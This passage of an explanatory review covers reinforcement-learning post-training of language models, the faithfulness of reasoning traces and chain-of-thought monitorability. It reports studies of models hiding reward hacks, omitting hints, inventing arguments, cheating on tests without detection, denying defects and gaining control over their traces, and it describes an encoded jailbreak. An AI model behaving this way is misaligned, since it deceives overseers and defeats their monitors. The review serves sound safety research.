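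All the models in the table could do each operation on its own with near-perfect accuracy. The columns show the percentage of problems combining these operations that each model solved before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model and combined examples seen | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | 64 attempts, before | 64 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
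| Qwen3-1.7B, 100 | 6.4 | 45.2 | 18.0 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 300 | 75.1 | 98.8 | 89.3 | 100 |
| Gemma-3-1B, none | 0 | 47.6 | 0 | 50.0 |

Qwen3 had learned the parts but never combined them successfully, so it received no reward. With a hundred examples, it succeeded occasionally, and reinforcement learning then raised both reliability and coverage.

By the usual test, Gemma gained an ability when it learned the combinations, because before training it had failed all 64 of its attempts on the test problems. But Qu found that Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once before training, and those rare successes were apparently enough to start the learning. By a stricter test, then, training amplified something Gemma could already do, though very rarely and on other problems.

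More detailed rewards can also provide a starting point. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a small Qwen model produced a target solution about 0.5% of the time. Rewarding only the complete solution failed, but a reward that gave credit for partial progress raised the rate to nearly 50%. The solution would usually have turned up within 256 attempts before training, so it would count under pass@256 as something the model could already do, even though training with the simpler reward did not bring it out.

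### Training that reaches further problems

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave a model correct solutions that it was failing to find itself on real mathematics problems. In each of three rounds, they sampled the model up to 256 times per training problem to find the limit of what it could solve. They then fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near or beyond that limit, and ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

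Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points across five models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model separately, the starting models left 538 test problems unsolved. The trained models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the starting models had solved, leaving 350 unsolved.

This suggests that a little imitation in the right place may be enough for reinforcement learning to start widening coverage, but since every round included teacher solutions, it doesn't show that reinforcement learning can do so alone. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B got 20.3% on MATH-500 with one attempt, while Zhang and colleagues measured 76.0% for the base version of that model. Some problems may have counted as unsolved because of the prompt, the answer format or a length limit, and training could have fixed those failures without improving the model's mathematics.

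The strongest claim of new ability comes from a search agent. In *KARL* (2026), researchers at the software company Databricks trained GLM 4.5 Air to search collections of documents. They trained one version to write biomedical reports from many sources, scoring each report by how many of the required facts it contained. After three rounds of training, the model's best score in two attempts (max@2) was higher than the starting model's best score in 16 (max@16).

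The whole curve moved up here, whereas simple sharpening would have raised the score for one attempt and left the best of 16 about the same. But the test had only 65 questions, and 16 attempts is a small number for this debate. Yue and colleagues' trained models also led at small *k*. The score also gives partial credit, so a higher maximum can mean more complete reports rather than answers to questions that the starting model could not handle at all.

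A second result has a similar weakness. On another search task, the researchers left out the training questions that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts. The trained model later solved 37.2% of these at least once. This could reflect generalisation to harder questions, but the untrained model might also have solved some of them with more attempts. For example, a model that solves a question 2% of the time has a 72% chance of failing all 16 attempts, and a 28% chance of solving it at least once in 16 new ones. Without a second sample from the untrained model, it's impossible to say how much of the 37.2% came from training.

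When its context fills up, the agent summarises its earlier searches. Using different models for the searching and the summarising gives clearer evidence that the agent had learned a skill. The table shows the accuracy of different combinations.

| Model that searches | Starting model summarises | Trained model summarises |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Trained model | 0.46 | 0.57 |

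Most of the gain came from better summaries, even when the starting model did the searching. As with the borrowed tokens, this shows where the improvement occurred, but not whether the starting model could occasionally have written summaries just as good.

### What the answer depends on

The type of task matters a great deal. On short problems with a fixed answer format, training often produces gains that an opening word or a better format could also produce. On a long task, small improvements per action compound. If an agent must get 100 actions right in a row and chooses correctly 90% of the time, its chance of finishing is about 0.003%, and even 256 attempts would succeed less than 1% of the time. At 98% per action, it finishes 13% of the time. More reliable actions alone let the agent do a task that was practically impossible before. This may be why the case that training adds new abilities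 looks stronger for agents than for competition problems.

Most of the experiments that found only sharpening were also short, so they are a poor guide to what the largest runs achieve. Verma trained for 200 updates and Wang and colleagues for 300, while R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400. Du and colleagues saw improvements in reasoning only when they trained for much longer. Verma did not test ProRL, a recipe with more updates and more varied tasks, but notes that it comes with stronger claims that training adds ability.

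The starting model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, because a model that never succeeds earns no reward, and one that often succeeds can gain little except reliability. Earlier training may also matter. Qu, Bansal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning applied directly to pretraining checkpoints could widen coverage, whereas applying it after fine-tuning narrowed the range of responses.

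Finally, people mean different things by "new". A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so no solution is ever completely absent. Yue and colleagues point out that even random tokens would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. "New" therefore has to mean something like "not found within a realistic number of attempts", and whether a solution counts as new depends on that number. With a limit of 16 attempts, Zhang and colleagues' trained model solved problems that its base model didn't, but at 256 the advantage was gone. For somebody who needs the right answer on the first attempt and can't check it, the rise from 10% to 19% is a real gain under either hypothesis.

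## Whether a trained trace is readable and honest

Someone who can't check an answer may want to read the trace instead, to see whether the reasoning is sound or the model took a shortcut. Rewarding final answers does little to make traces suitable for this. For example, R1-Zero's reward covered only the result and the tags, so the model could write anything between the tags.

Such a reader needs three different things from a trace.

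| Property | Meaning | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | A person can follow the text | People or another model grade its clarity |
| Needed | The answer depends on the text | Researchers cut, alter or replace the trace and see whether the answer changes |
| Faithful | The text states what in fact led to the answer | Researchers plant a hint in the question and check whether the trace mentions it |

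Suppose a question says that a professor favours option B, and the model writes a fluent argument for B without mentioning the professor. The trace is readable, but it isn't faithful if the professor's opinion decided the answer. The trace also wasn't needed if the model would have chosen B without writing anything.

### Mixed languages

R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a trace, which *DeepSeek-R1* attributes to a base model trained mainly on those two languages. When DeepSeek trained R1, it therefore added a reward for consistency:

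$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the trace}}$$

A trace of 1,000 words with 100 in the wrong language gets a language-consistency score of 0.9. DeepSeek added this score directly to the other rewards. If a right answer gets 1, a wrong answer can never get a higher total than a right one, however well it keeps to one language. But when all the answers in a group are equally good, GRPO magnifies small differences in consistency, as it does with length penalties.

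DeepSeek tested the reward for using one language on a distilled Qwen model with 7 billion weights. The model's traces stayed in one language throughout reinforcement learning, whereas without the reward they steadily mixed languages more. The reward slightly lowered accuracy in programming and left accuracy in mathematics about the same. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer traces they can read.

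Keeping traces readable may reduce accuracy more in languages other than English. In *Think Natively* (2025), researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion weights using a reward for reasoning in the language of the question. When they removed that reward, accuracy rose, but the model answered every question in English. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that a small model distilled from R1 kept to the right language in English and Chinese but not in several others. Readers of those languages may therefore get traces they can't follow, even if an English speaker could.

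### Illegible traces

A trace can also be hard to read in any language. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* notes that researchers have seen illegible reasoning in OpenAI's models, but describes difficulty reproducing it in open models. It also warns that language models are limited as judges of clarity. A judge might, for instance, mark down a switch into Chinese that makes sense in context.

Faulty hosting can also produce illegible traces. An early finding was that R1 often wrote them, but when another researcher ran the same code through a different hosting company, most of the illegibility disappeared and R1 answered more accurately. So for open models, the evidence that training for right answers makes traces illegible is weaker than the early finding suggested. Outsiders can't run the same check on a company's unreleased models.

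### Whether the answer depends on the trace

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether prompted traces were needed. They gave a 175-billion-weight assistant multiple-choice questions with "Let's think step by step", then changed its traces in four ways:

- They cut the trace short and asked for an answer.
- They inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there.
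- They reworded the beginning of the trace and let the model continue.
- They replaced the trace with rows of dots.

In one question, 30% of a population owns a television, and 24% of those people own at least four. The model correctly worked out that 7.2% of the population owns at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its written reasoning, it calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67% instead, so its answer depended on what was written.

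The table shows four of the eight tasks. The last two columns give roughly the average chance, in per cent, that the answer changed, across all the points where the researchers cut the trace or inserted a mistake.

| Task | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 44 | 52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 26 | 31 |
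| MMLU (exam questions) | 68 | 71 | 12 | 21 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 2 | 7 |

On easy science questions, the model's answer was nearly always already set before it wrote anything. On LogiQA, writing a trace often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy.

Filler dots did not improve accuracy, and rewording the traces barely changed it. This suggests that the traces helped through their ordinary meaning, not through extra computation or information hidden in the choice of words.

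Larger models depended on their traces less. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion weights more often changed its answer after reasoning than one with 175 billion. The larger model isn't necessarily less honest, because it may be able to answer more questions without writing out its reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, a follow-up study, examines this possibility.

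Similar tests on trained models are harder to interpret. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that cutting off the end of a trace had less effect than inserting a wrong final value, especially for models distilled from R1. The models often copied the wrong value. The researchers suggest that reasoning may continue inside the model after the cut. But long traces from trained models often reach an answer and then check it, so the part before the cut may already have contained the result.

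### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the planted hint in 2023, in tests of prompted models such as GPT-3.5. They biased the prompt towards one answer, for instance by including worked examples in which the right option followed a pattern. According to Lanham and colleagues, the model's answer followed the bias, but the model gave a different explanation in its trace and didn't mention the pattern.

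The most direct comparison of trained and prompted traces comes from Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* They asked models MMLU questions with and without a cue, always adding "Let's think step by step", and kept the cases in which the cue changed the answer to the one it suggested. A language model then judged whether the trace described this influence, rather than just repeating the cue. The table shows the percentage of traces that passed.

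| Cue | Qwen (QwQ) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best model without reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47 | 68 | 59 | 13 |
| A black square beside the right option in earlier examples | 17 | 35 | 25 | 3 |
| A long argument for one option | 16 | 47 | 34 | 2 |
| An answer attributed to the model itself | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model as R1, described the professor's influence only 7% of the time. When the user asked "Are you sure?", every model's rate was near zero.

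Trained traces are usually longer, so they have more room to mention a cue. Length probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since the trained models also did better on a score that penalises false mentions. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because V3 had been through other post-training. Chua and Evans suspect that training with reward models, which score a whole response for how well it reads, had led models like V3 to leave cues out.

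### Anthropic's study of 2025

In April 2025, Anthropic published a less encouraging study of two trained models, DeepSeek-R1 and its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers gave the models six types of hint, some pointing to the right option and some to a wrong one. The hints included a professor's opinion, invented metadata containing an answer, and a message telling the model "you have gained unauthorized access to the system" and giving an answer. When a model used a hint, the researchers checked whether its trace mentioned the hint.

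Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the more worrying kinds of hint, such as unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Both models mentioned hints less often on harder questions.

The researchers expected that training on difficult problems would help, because a model that relies more on its trace might write more of its real reasons there. They trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on mathematics and programming, rewarding it for results. The mention rate rose at first, by 63% of its starting value on one benchmark and 41% on another. It then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, despite much more training. If the 63% rise was on MMLU and the 41% rise on GPQA, the starting rates were at most about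 17% and 14%.

In a further experiment, they trained models to hack the reward. Each question contained a hint to a wrong answer, and the model earned its reward by choosing that answer. The models learned to choose it on more than 99% of questions. In most of the test environments, fewer than 2% of their traces mentioned the hack, and many contained an invented argument for the wrong answer. For example, when asked what increases the risk of cancer, a model might argue at length for fish because a hint had pointed to it.

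*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a similar outcome in arithmetic. In its training data, 75% of hints were correct, so a model could score about 75% by copying them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to follow hints even when they were wrong, but its traces rarely mentioned them. Using the hints increased the model's reward, and it had no incentive to disclose them. Changes to the training made the traces mention hints more often.

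### One model, many rates

Later studies produced very different figures. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models hints that pointed to wrong answers. The rate at which models mentioned the hints, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4, ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had almost no relation to model size. R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice what Anthropic had found.

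In *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Cornish and Rogers (2025) gave R1 logic puzzles and found a higher or lower rate depending on whether the hint was harmful or helpful. This table collects the results for R1.

| Study | Hint | R1's traces that mention it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cornish and Rogers | Strong harmful hint | 94.6 |
| Young | Five types, all pointing to wrong answers | 74.8 |
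| Chua and Evans | Professor's opinion | 59 |
| Anthropic | Average of six types | 39 |
| Anthropic | More worrying types | 19 |
| Cornish and Rogers | Helpful hint | under 2 |

No single number describes how faithful R1 is. Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, which may have made them easier to notice and mention, and the hosted version of R1 may have changed. Correct hints also complicate the test, because a model that first answers wrongly may find the right answer by itself on a second attempt, in which case the hint had no influence to disclose. But helpful hints did affect R1 in the logic puzzles, where they made it recheck its answers significantly less often.

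The measured rate of faithfulness also depends on the judge. In Young's study, a second method accepted any trace with certain keywords and asked three language models to judge the rest. For hints about a professor's opinion, this method counted 97.3% of traces as faithful, while Claude Sonnet 4 counted 53.9%. The traces nearly always mentioned the professor, but Sonnet often judged that the reasoning didn't depend on the professor's opinion.

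Someone who sees only the final answer learns even less. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young concludes that models suppress the information, but a short reply to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

### Omissions on easy questions

A trace can leave something out without being false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that a trace has to compress a computation spread across the whole model into a line of text, so some loss is unavoidable. Other tests judged many of the traces that the hint test marked as unfaithful to be faithful, including over half for some Llama and Gemma models. This is a fair defence of traces as partial explanations, but it is less helpful to a reader looking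 for the factor that a trace left out, and it doesn't cover the invented arguments in Anthropic's experiment.

Another objection is that a model can use a simple hint without written reasoning. It can copy "the answer is C" in one step, so the hint can affect the answer without appearing in the trace. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, suggests in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) treating the trace as a tool for memory and planning rather than as an account of the model's reasoning. On this view, the important test is whether a model can hide reasoning that it needs to write down. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that their questions were too easy to require a trace.

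Testing this requires a hint that is difficult to use. For example, the hint might give the position of the right option as the remainder of a long division. Dhoot compared simple hints with complex ones that required computation in 11 models from six families, extending a study of Gemini models by Emmons and colleagues. Models often followed simple hints without mentioning them. When the hint was complex, they chose the option it indicated hardly more often than they would have without a hint.

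This supports the view that long reasoning is hard for models to conceal. But a hard task can have an easy shortcut. Microsoft AI's model, for example, searched the internet for the published fix to a difficult software bug, and copying that fix would have taken little reasoning. Results from complex hints don't show that a trace would mention such a shortcut.

### Reading the hidden states instead of the words

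If the words leave something out, the hidden states behind them may still contain it. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, trained small models to write an explanation followed by a claim that a program could check, such as how an algorithm's running time grows. An added classifier averaged the hidden states over the explanation and tried to predict the correct claim. The training loss had three parts:

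$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{claim}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{consistency}}$$

The first part trains the model to predict the text, and the second trains it to make the right claim. The third rewards hidden states from which the classifier can decode that claim.

On computer code, the match between hidden states and claims reached 98.6%, compared with 28.6% without the third part, but the explanations were still wrong. One model made correct claims about a sorting algorithm but wrote in its explanation that the code "computes the sum of a list with a single pass". In a follow-up test, explanations gave the right running time in about 18% of cases, below the 33% expected from guessing among the three options.

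Much of this failure came from the researchers' decision to train the models on explanations that didn't match the code. Increasing the weight on the third part of the loss by up to 10,000 times didn't improve the text. That part rewards what the hidden states contain, and nothing in the training rewarded accurate words.

Other experiments in the study show why readable hidden states aren't enough. In one, the classifier read explanations of mathematical proofs. When the researchers paired a valid proof with an explanation of why it failed, the classifier always predicted failure, because it had learned what the explanation claimed rather than whether the proof was valid.

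In an artificial task, a model trained without the third part made the right claim every time, but the classifier could recover the claim from the model's explanation in under 5% of cases, so the model was evidently bypassing its explanation. To measure what drove the claims, the researchers replaced the hidden states of one explanation with those of another. The claim changed to match the substituted explanation in 31% of cases for the ordinary model and in 73–89% for models trained with the third part.

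Training can therefore make a model use its explanation more, at least in this simple setting. These models were tiny by current standards, and none had been through reinforcement learning, so the percentages are weak evidence about R1 or Claude. The experiments show that it takes separate tests to establish whether a trace's hidden states contain information, whether that information affects the answer, and whether the words express it.

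## What happens when training shapes the trace itself

Reinforcement learning on final answers is supposed to put no pressure on the trace, but other training signals often do. Pressure here means any signal that rewards what a trace says or how it reads. DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language is a mild, deliberate example. Developers have also applied such pressure by accident, which is a problem for anyone who checks traces for signs of misbehaviour.

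### How pressure reaches the trace

Training shapes the trace most directly when the grader receives it together with the answer. To prevent this, developers have to remove the trace before grading, and that step can fail. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, describes several such failures. One technical error exposed traces to the reward in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes, and it also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error affected under 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training.

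Redwood thinks that inspecting 100 random grader inputs would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of inputs contain a trace, a random sample of 100 has only a 0.02% chance of including none of them, but if 0.01% do, that chance rises to 99%. Finding rare errors therefore requires an automatic test, such as altering many traces and checking whether the rewards change.

Some graders at OpenAI also saw traces during training. OpenAI showed Redwood a draft of its analysis, which concluded that the damage was probably small. Redwood mostly agrees in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, but explains why average scores can't establish this. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of responses. If it marked down one kind of worrying statement that appeared in 0.1% of those, that would affect 15 responses per million (the review's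 figure is ten times too high). That is too few to change an overall score for how much traces reveal, but in a very large training run it could be enough to teach the model not to make such statements.

Penalising bad thoughts can remove them from the text without removing the behaviour. Google found this in a small training run, where the share of reward hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to a safety card quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026).

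Training can also change the trace when the grader sees only the answer, because the same weights produce both. If a reward model gives higher scores to answers that express no doubt, training makes expressions of doubt less likely in answers and may also make them less likely in traces. Researchers call this spillover. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which supervising only outputs made traces less revealing, even on tasks outside the training set.

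Spillover from rewards for the answer may affect the trace more than the accidental exposures do. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has made an informed guess, as an outsider, that Anthropic's models write out much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, largely because Anthropic's training in effect optimises the trace. He doesn't think the accidental exposures are the main cause. He suggests that the models don't distinguish strongly between thinking and answering, and sometimes do their thinking in the answer, so rewards for one affect the other.

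The third route is training on older models' traces, which developers often use to fine-tune a new model before reinforcement learning. The new model may inherit any changes that earlier pressure made to those traces. Even fresh traces can reflect a preference for how reasoning should look. For example, R1-Zero's traces were rewritten in a conversational style for R1's first fine-tuning stage.

### The case for restraint

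In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) for protecting traces from such pressure. They were mainly interested in monitors, automated systems that read a model's traces and flag signs of misbehaviour. A trace's monitorability is how well it lets a reader or monitor detect misbehaviour.

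Their argument depends on the difference between training and prompting. When a reward depends only on the result, training reinforces whatever text helps the model produce that result. The trace may therefore contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat. When a model without reasoning training is prompted for a trace, the trace is ordinary output, which earlier training has already rewarded for looking helpful and harmless.

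Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a trace might reveal what a model is doing. The model may need to write out its reasoning because the task is too long to do without it, or it may tend to write it out even when it doesn't need to. Redwood Research thinks training against the trace mostly weakens this tendency and does little to help a model do without the written steps it needs.

They recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the scores and consider them when deciding what to train or release. If the scores fall during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. They don't recommend for or against showing traces to users. Users who saw the traces could report problems, but the company might then feel pressure to make them look safe.

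The case for restraint isn't absolute. Korbak and colleagues say researchers don't yet know what kinds and amounts of training pressure on the reasoning are harmless. They would also accept a small loss of monitorability if supervising the reasoning made a model much better aligned.

OpenAI has gone further in public. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, it restated an "ongoing commitment" not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the traces of its frontier reasoning models. The commitment covers only direct pressure, not spillover.

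### Teaching a model to reason about rules

OpenAI had already found a way to shape what its models reason about while keeping the trace away from the grader. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes training models on the text of written safety rules, so that they reason about the rules before answering. The training has three stages:

1. **Writing examples.** A reasoning model receives requests together with the relevant safety rules, and writes traces that apply the rules.
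2. **Fine-tuning.** The trainer removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes a model on the traces and answers. The model has to learn the rules in order to reproduce the traces.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** A judge model scores new answers against the rules, without seeing the traces.

The second stage is a form of context distillation, in which a model learns to behave as if certain text were still in its prompt. STaR similarly deletes its hints before fine-tuning. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, reproduces an OpenAI example in which a user encodes a request for illicit information to get it past the model's safety training. A fixed list of forbidden words would miss the encoded request, but a model that decodes it in its trace can check the decoded request against the rules.

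OpenAI used the method on its o-series models and reported that they followed its policies very precisely. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), the method outperformed earlier ones. The survey also cites later work in which fine-tuning on simple reasoning gave comparable safety, so the model may not need long deliberation.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that the start of a reasoning trace strongly indicates whether the model will refuse or comply, and that later thinking often has little influence on the decision. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports a clearer benefit from longer thinking in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. When attacks supplied a harmful opening for the model's response, longer thinking reduced their success rate by 9.5% to 35.2%.

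These results are compatible. If the opening usually decides the outcome, an attack that controls the opening introduces a mistake that later reasoning can correct, while an ordinary request may not produce such a mistake.

Whether reasoning makes a model safer depends on what the reasoning is about. The same study found that simple distillation of reasoning ability systematically weakened safety, whether or not the resulting models used long thinking. Ren and colleagues' models likewise became more willing to comply with harmful requests after training on mathematical traces. Deliberative alignment instead uses traces about the rules.

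Hiding the trace from the judge doesn't remove all pressure on it, because the fine-tuning stage trains the model to reproduce particular traces. A comment on *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* relays the view of Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who had seen traces from OpenAI's o3 at several points in its training. Schoen reportedly thought the fine-tuning stage was the most likely reason the traces became harder to read. The comment also notes that o3 still scored as more monitorable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose traces were much cleaner, so a trace can be awkward to read and still reveal a lot.

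### Rewarding traces that predict the output

Anwar and colleagues argue that developers should train for monitorability instead of only trying not to damage it. Their reward is conditional mutual information, which measures how much a trace reveals about the output that follows it, beyond what the prompt already reveals. The reward doesn't depend on a monitor's verdict or on labels for bad behaviour.

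For each prompt *x*, the model writes *n* traces *z*, each followed by an output *o*. The reward for trace *i* is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\,\log\frac{p_{\text{own}}}{p_{\text{average}}}$$

where |*o*| is the length of the output in tokens. The numerator is the probability that the model gives to the output after its own trace. The denominator is the average probability of the same output after all *n* traces.

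Suppose the model writes four traces for a multiple-choice question and answers B after the first. The reward does not depend on whether B is correct. If B has a probability of 0.8 after that trace and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after the others, the average is 0.25 and the reward is log(0.8/0.25), or about 1.16. If B has a probability of 0.3 after every trace, the reward is zero, because the first trace made B no more likely than the others did.

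The trainer caps the highest quarter of the rewards for each prompt, so that training concentrates on the less informative traces. To stop the model from earning reward by giving words private meanings, the trainer also penalises it when the outputs that follow a given trace differ from those of the starting model. The reward updates only how the model writes the trace, and the penalty updates only how it writes the output.

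Anwar and colleagues tested the method on models whose traces had become less informative. They had trained a Qwen model to cheat on programming tests without revealing it, and a gpt-oss model to deny defects in a company's products. The table compares the new reward with a control that rewards longer traces. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Before | Informative traces rewarded | Longer traces rewarded |
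|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheat | 86.3 | 26.6 | 64.4 |
| Cheating programs that the monitor flags | 1.4 | 37.4 | 3.9 |
| Replies that deny a defect | 55.6 | 24.5 | 15.8 |
| Denials that the monitor flags | 39.5 | 93.1 | 38.8 |

In the programming test, the monitor wrongly flagged 3.9% of honest programs after training, up from 2.9%. The length control produced fewer denials of defects than the new method, but only because the model refused to answer 67.1% of the time.

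The reward changed what the models did as well as what they wrote. Before training, about 85% of all programs cheated without being flagged by the monitor. Afterwards, about 17% did. If the monitor had still flagged only 1.4% of cheating, the figure would have been about 26%, so most of the improvement came from the models cheating less. A further test suggested that the model had learned to write traces that it already tended to follow with correct code. This means that the method does more than make existing reasoning visible.

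The evidence from shortened traces is weaker. Training gpt-oss-120b to write less lowered its monitorability on graduate-level science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 on a four-point scale, with a language model judging how complete and clear the traces were. The new reward recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the token savings. On competition mathematics, it recovered 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the savings. Rewarding length alone was competitive here, so much of the recovery may come from writing more. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* had also found longer traces easier to monitor.

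The method also helped with a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, whose traces nobody had deliberately degraded. Monitors read unfinished traces and predicted whether the response would be safe. The table shows one monitor's balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

| Set of harmful requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 63.8 | 74.6 |
| StrongREJECT | 68.1 | 73.4 |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5 | 69.8 |

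The traces became slightly shorter, so length can't explain these gains. The evidence that the traces had more influence on answers is weaker. Among the shortened gpt-oss models, the share of traces with at least one passage that clearly affected the answer rose from 37.4% to 41.9%, but the uncertainty ranges for those figures overlap heavily.

The reward can be high even when a trace is unfaithful. A long argument for B predicts the answer B very well, even if the model chose B because of a hint that the trace never mentions. Informative traces can therefore still fail the faithfulness tests with planted hints. The method should help most where the output doesn't match the trace.

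The experiments also leave open whether the gains would survive further training or attempts to evade a monitor. After accounting for length, Anwar and colleagues found no meaningful increase in one model's ability to control its traces, but they checked this only on science questions.

### How much control models have over their traces

Monitoring is more reliable if a model can't deliberately change how its trace reads. In March 2026, OpenAI measured this ability in 13 reasoning models with CoT-Control, a test of over 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the trace, such as to use only lowercase letters, avoid certain keywords or end every sentence with a given word.

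The models followed the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They usually interpreted it correctly, and often wrote in the trace that they were breaking it but continued. Telling them that somebody was monitoring the trace raised their compliance rates only slightly. Larger models had somewhat more control over the trace, while longer reasoning reduced that control. During reinforcement learning on mathematics, the compliance rate of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, fell by more than a factor of ten.

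Eight months later, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI reported a less reassuring result in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase a model's control over its traces. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (Yong, Arnav and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of their findings. Control rose during reinforcement learning in models of the same class as OpenAI's Astra, and student models trained on the traces of a more controllable teacher acquired some of its control.

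The findings are compatible if reinforcement learning can have different effects in different settings. OLMo-3-7B is a small model, and the reinforcement learning for this version used only mathematics problems, which don't reward following instructions about style. Frontier models are trained on many kinds of task, some of which probably reward following detailed instructions. That skill may carry over to the trace, which would be another case of spillover. Neither study's published summary describes a test that isolates this cause.

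Trace length may explain part of OLMo's decline. An instruction such as "use only lowercase letters" fails if the model breaks it once. If each sentence has a 99% chance of complying, a trace of 50 sentences complies throughout 61% of the time, and one of 300 sentences only 5%. So if reinforcement learning makes traces six times as long, the score can fall more than tenfold even though the model's control over each sentence stays the same. Comparing traces of equal length would separate the effect of length from any loss of control.

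Models also differ in whose traces they learn from. A model trained by reinforcement learning alone learns only from its own, while a commercial model may also learn from those of its predecessors. If each generation passes some control to the next, control could build up even though no single training run adds much.

Results also depend on which models researchers test. Cheng wrote in October 2026 that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control than any current model, and that Gemini models generally have more than OpenAI's. Nobody noticed this when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

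A single score for control can also mislead. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and distinguished instructions to leave something out from instructions to add text or change the style. Models better at leaving things out were sometimes less monitorable, while models better at adding text or changing style were mostly more monitorable. A rise in the average could therefore be harmless or worrying, depending on which kind of control has grown. The paper recommends reporting the two kinds separately.

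The November findings are the better guide to the newest models because they cover models of that class. OpenAI had cautioned in March that it didn't know why control was low or whether it would stay low. The earlier result is still good evidence that training on final answers doesn't automatically give a model control over its trace.

### Solving problems without a trace

Control matters less if a model doesn't need to write out its reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that base models that predict text better (those with lower perplexity) can solve more problems without writing a trace. Some architectural changes have the same effect.

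This is consistent with the theory that long chains of dependent steps need written results, but it changes how many results the model has to write. Suppose a task has 12 dependent steps. A model that can do two steps at a time needs to write five intermediate results before the answer. A model that can do four at a time needs to write only two, and it can do a four-step task without writing any. Better pretraining can therefore make traces less complete even if nobody trains on them.

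A model that can work without a trace doesn't necessarily do so. Anwar and colleagues give the example of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which generally writes out its reasoning but can leave information out when told to. Wang and colleagues therefore call the ability to control the trace and the ability to solve problems without one imperfect proxies for monitorability, though they expect monitoring to become harder as models improve.

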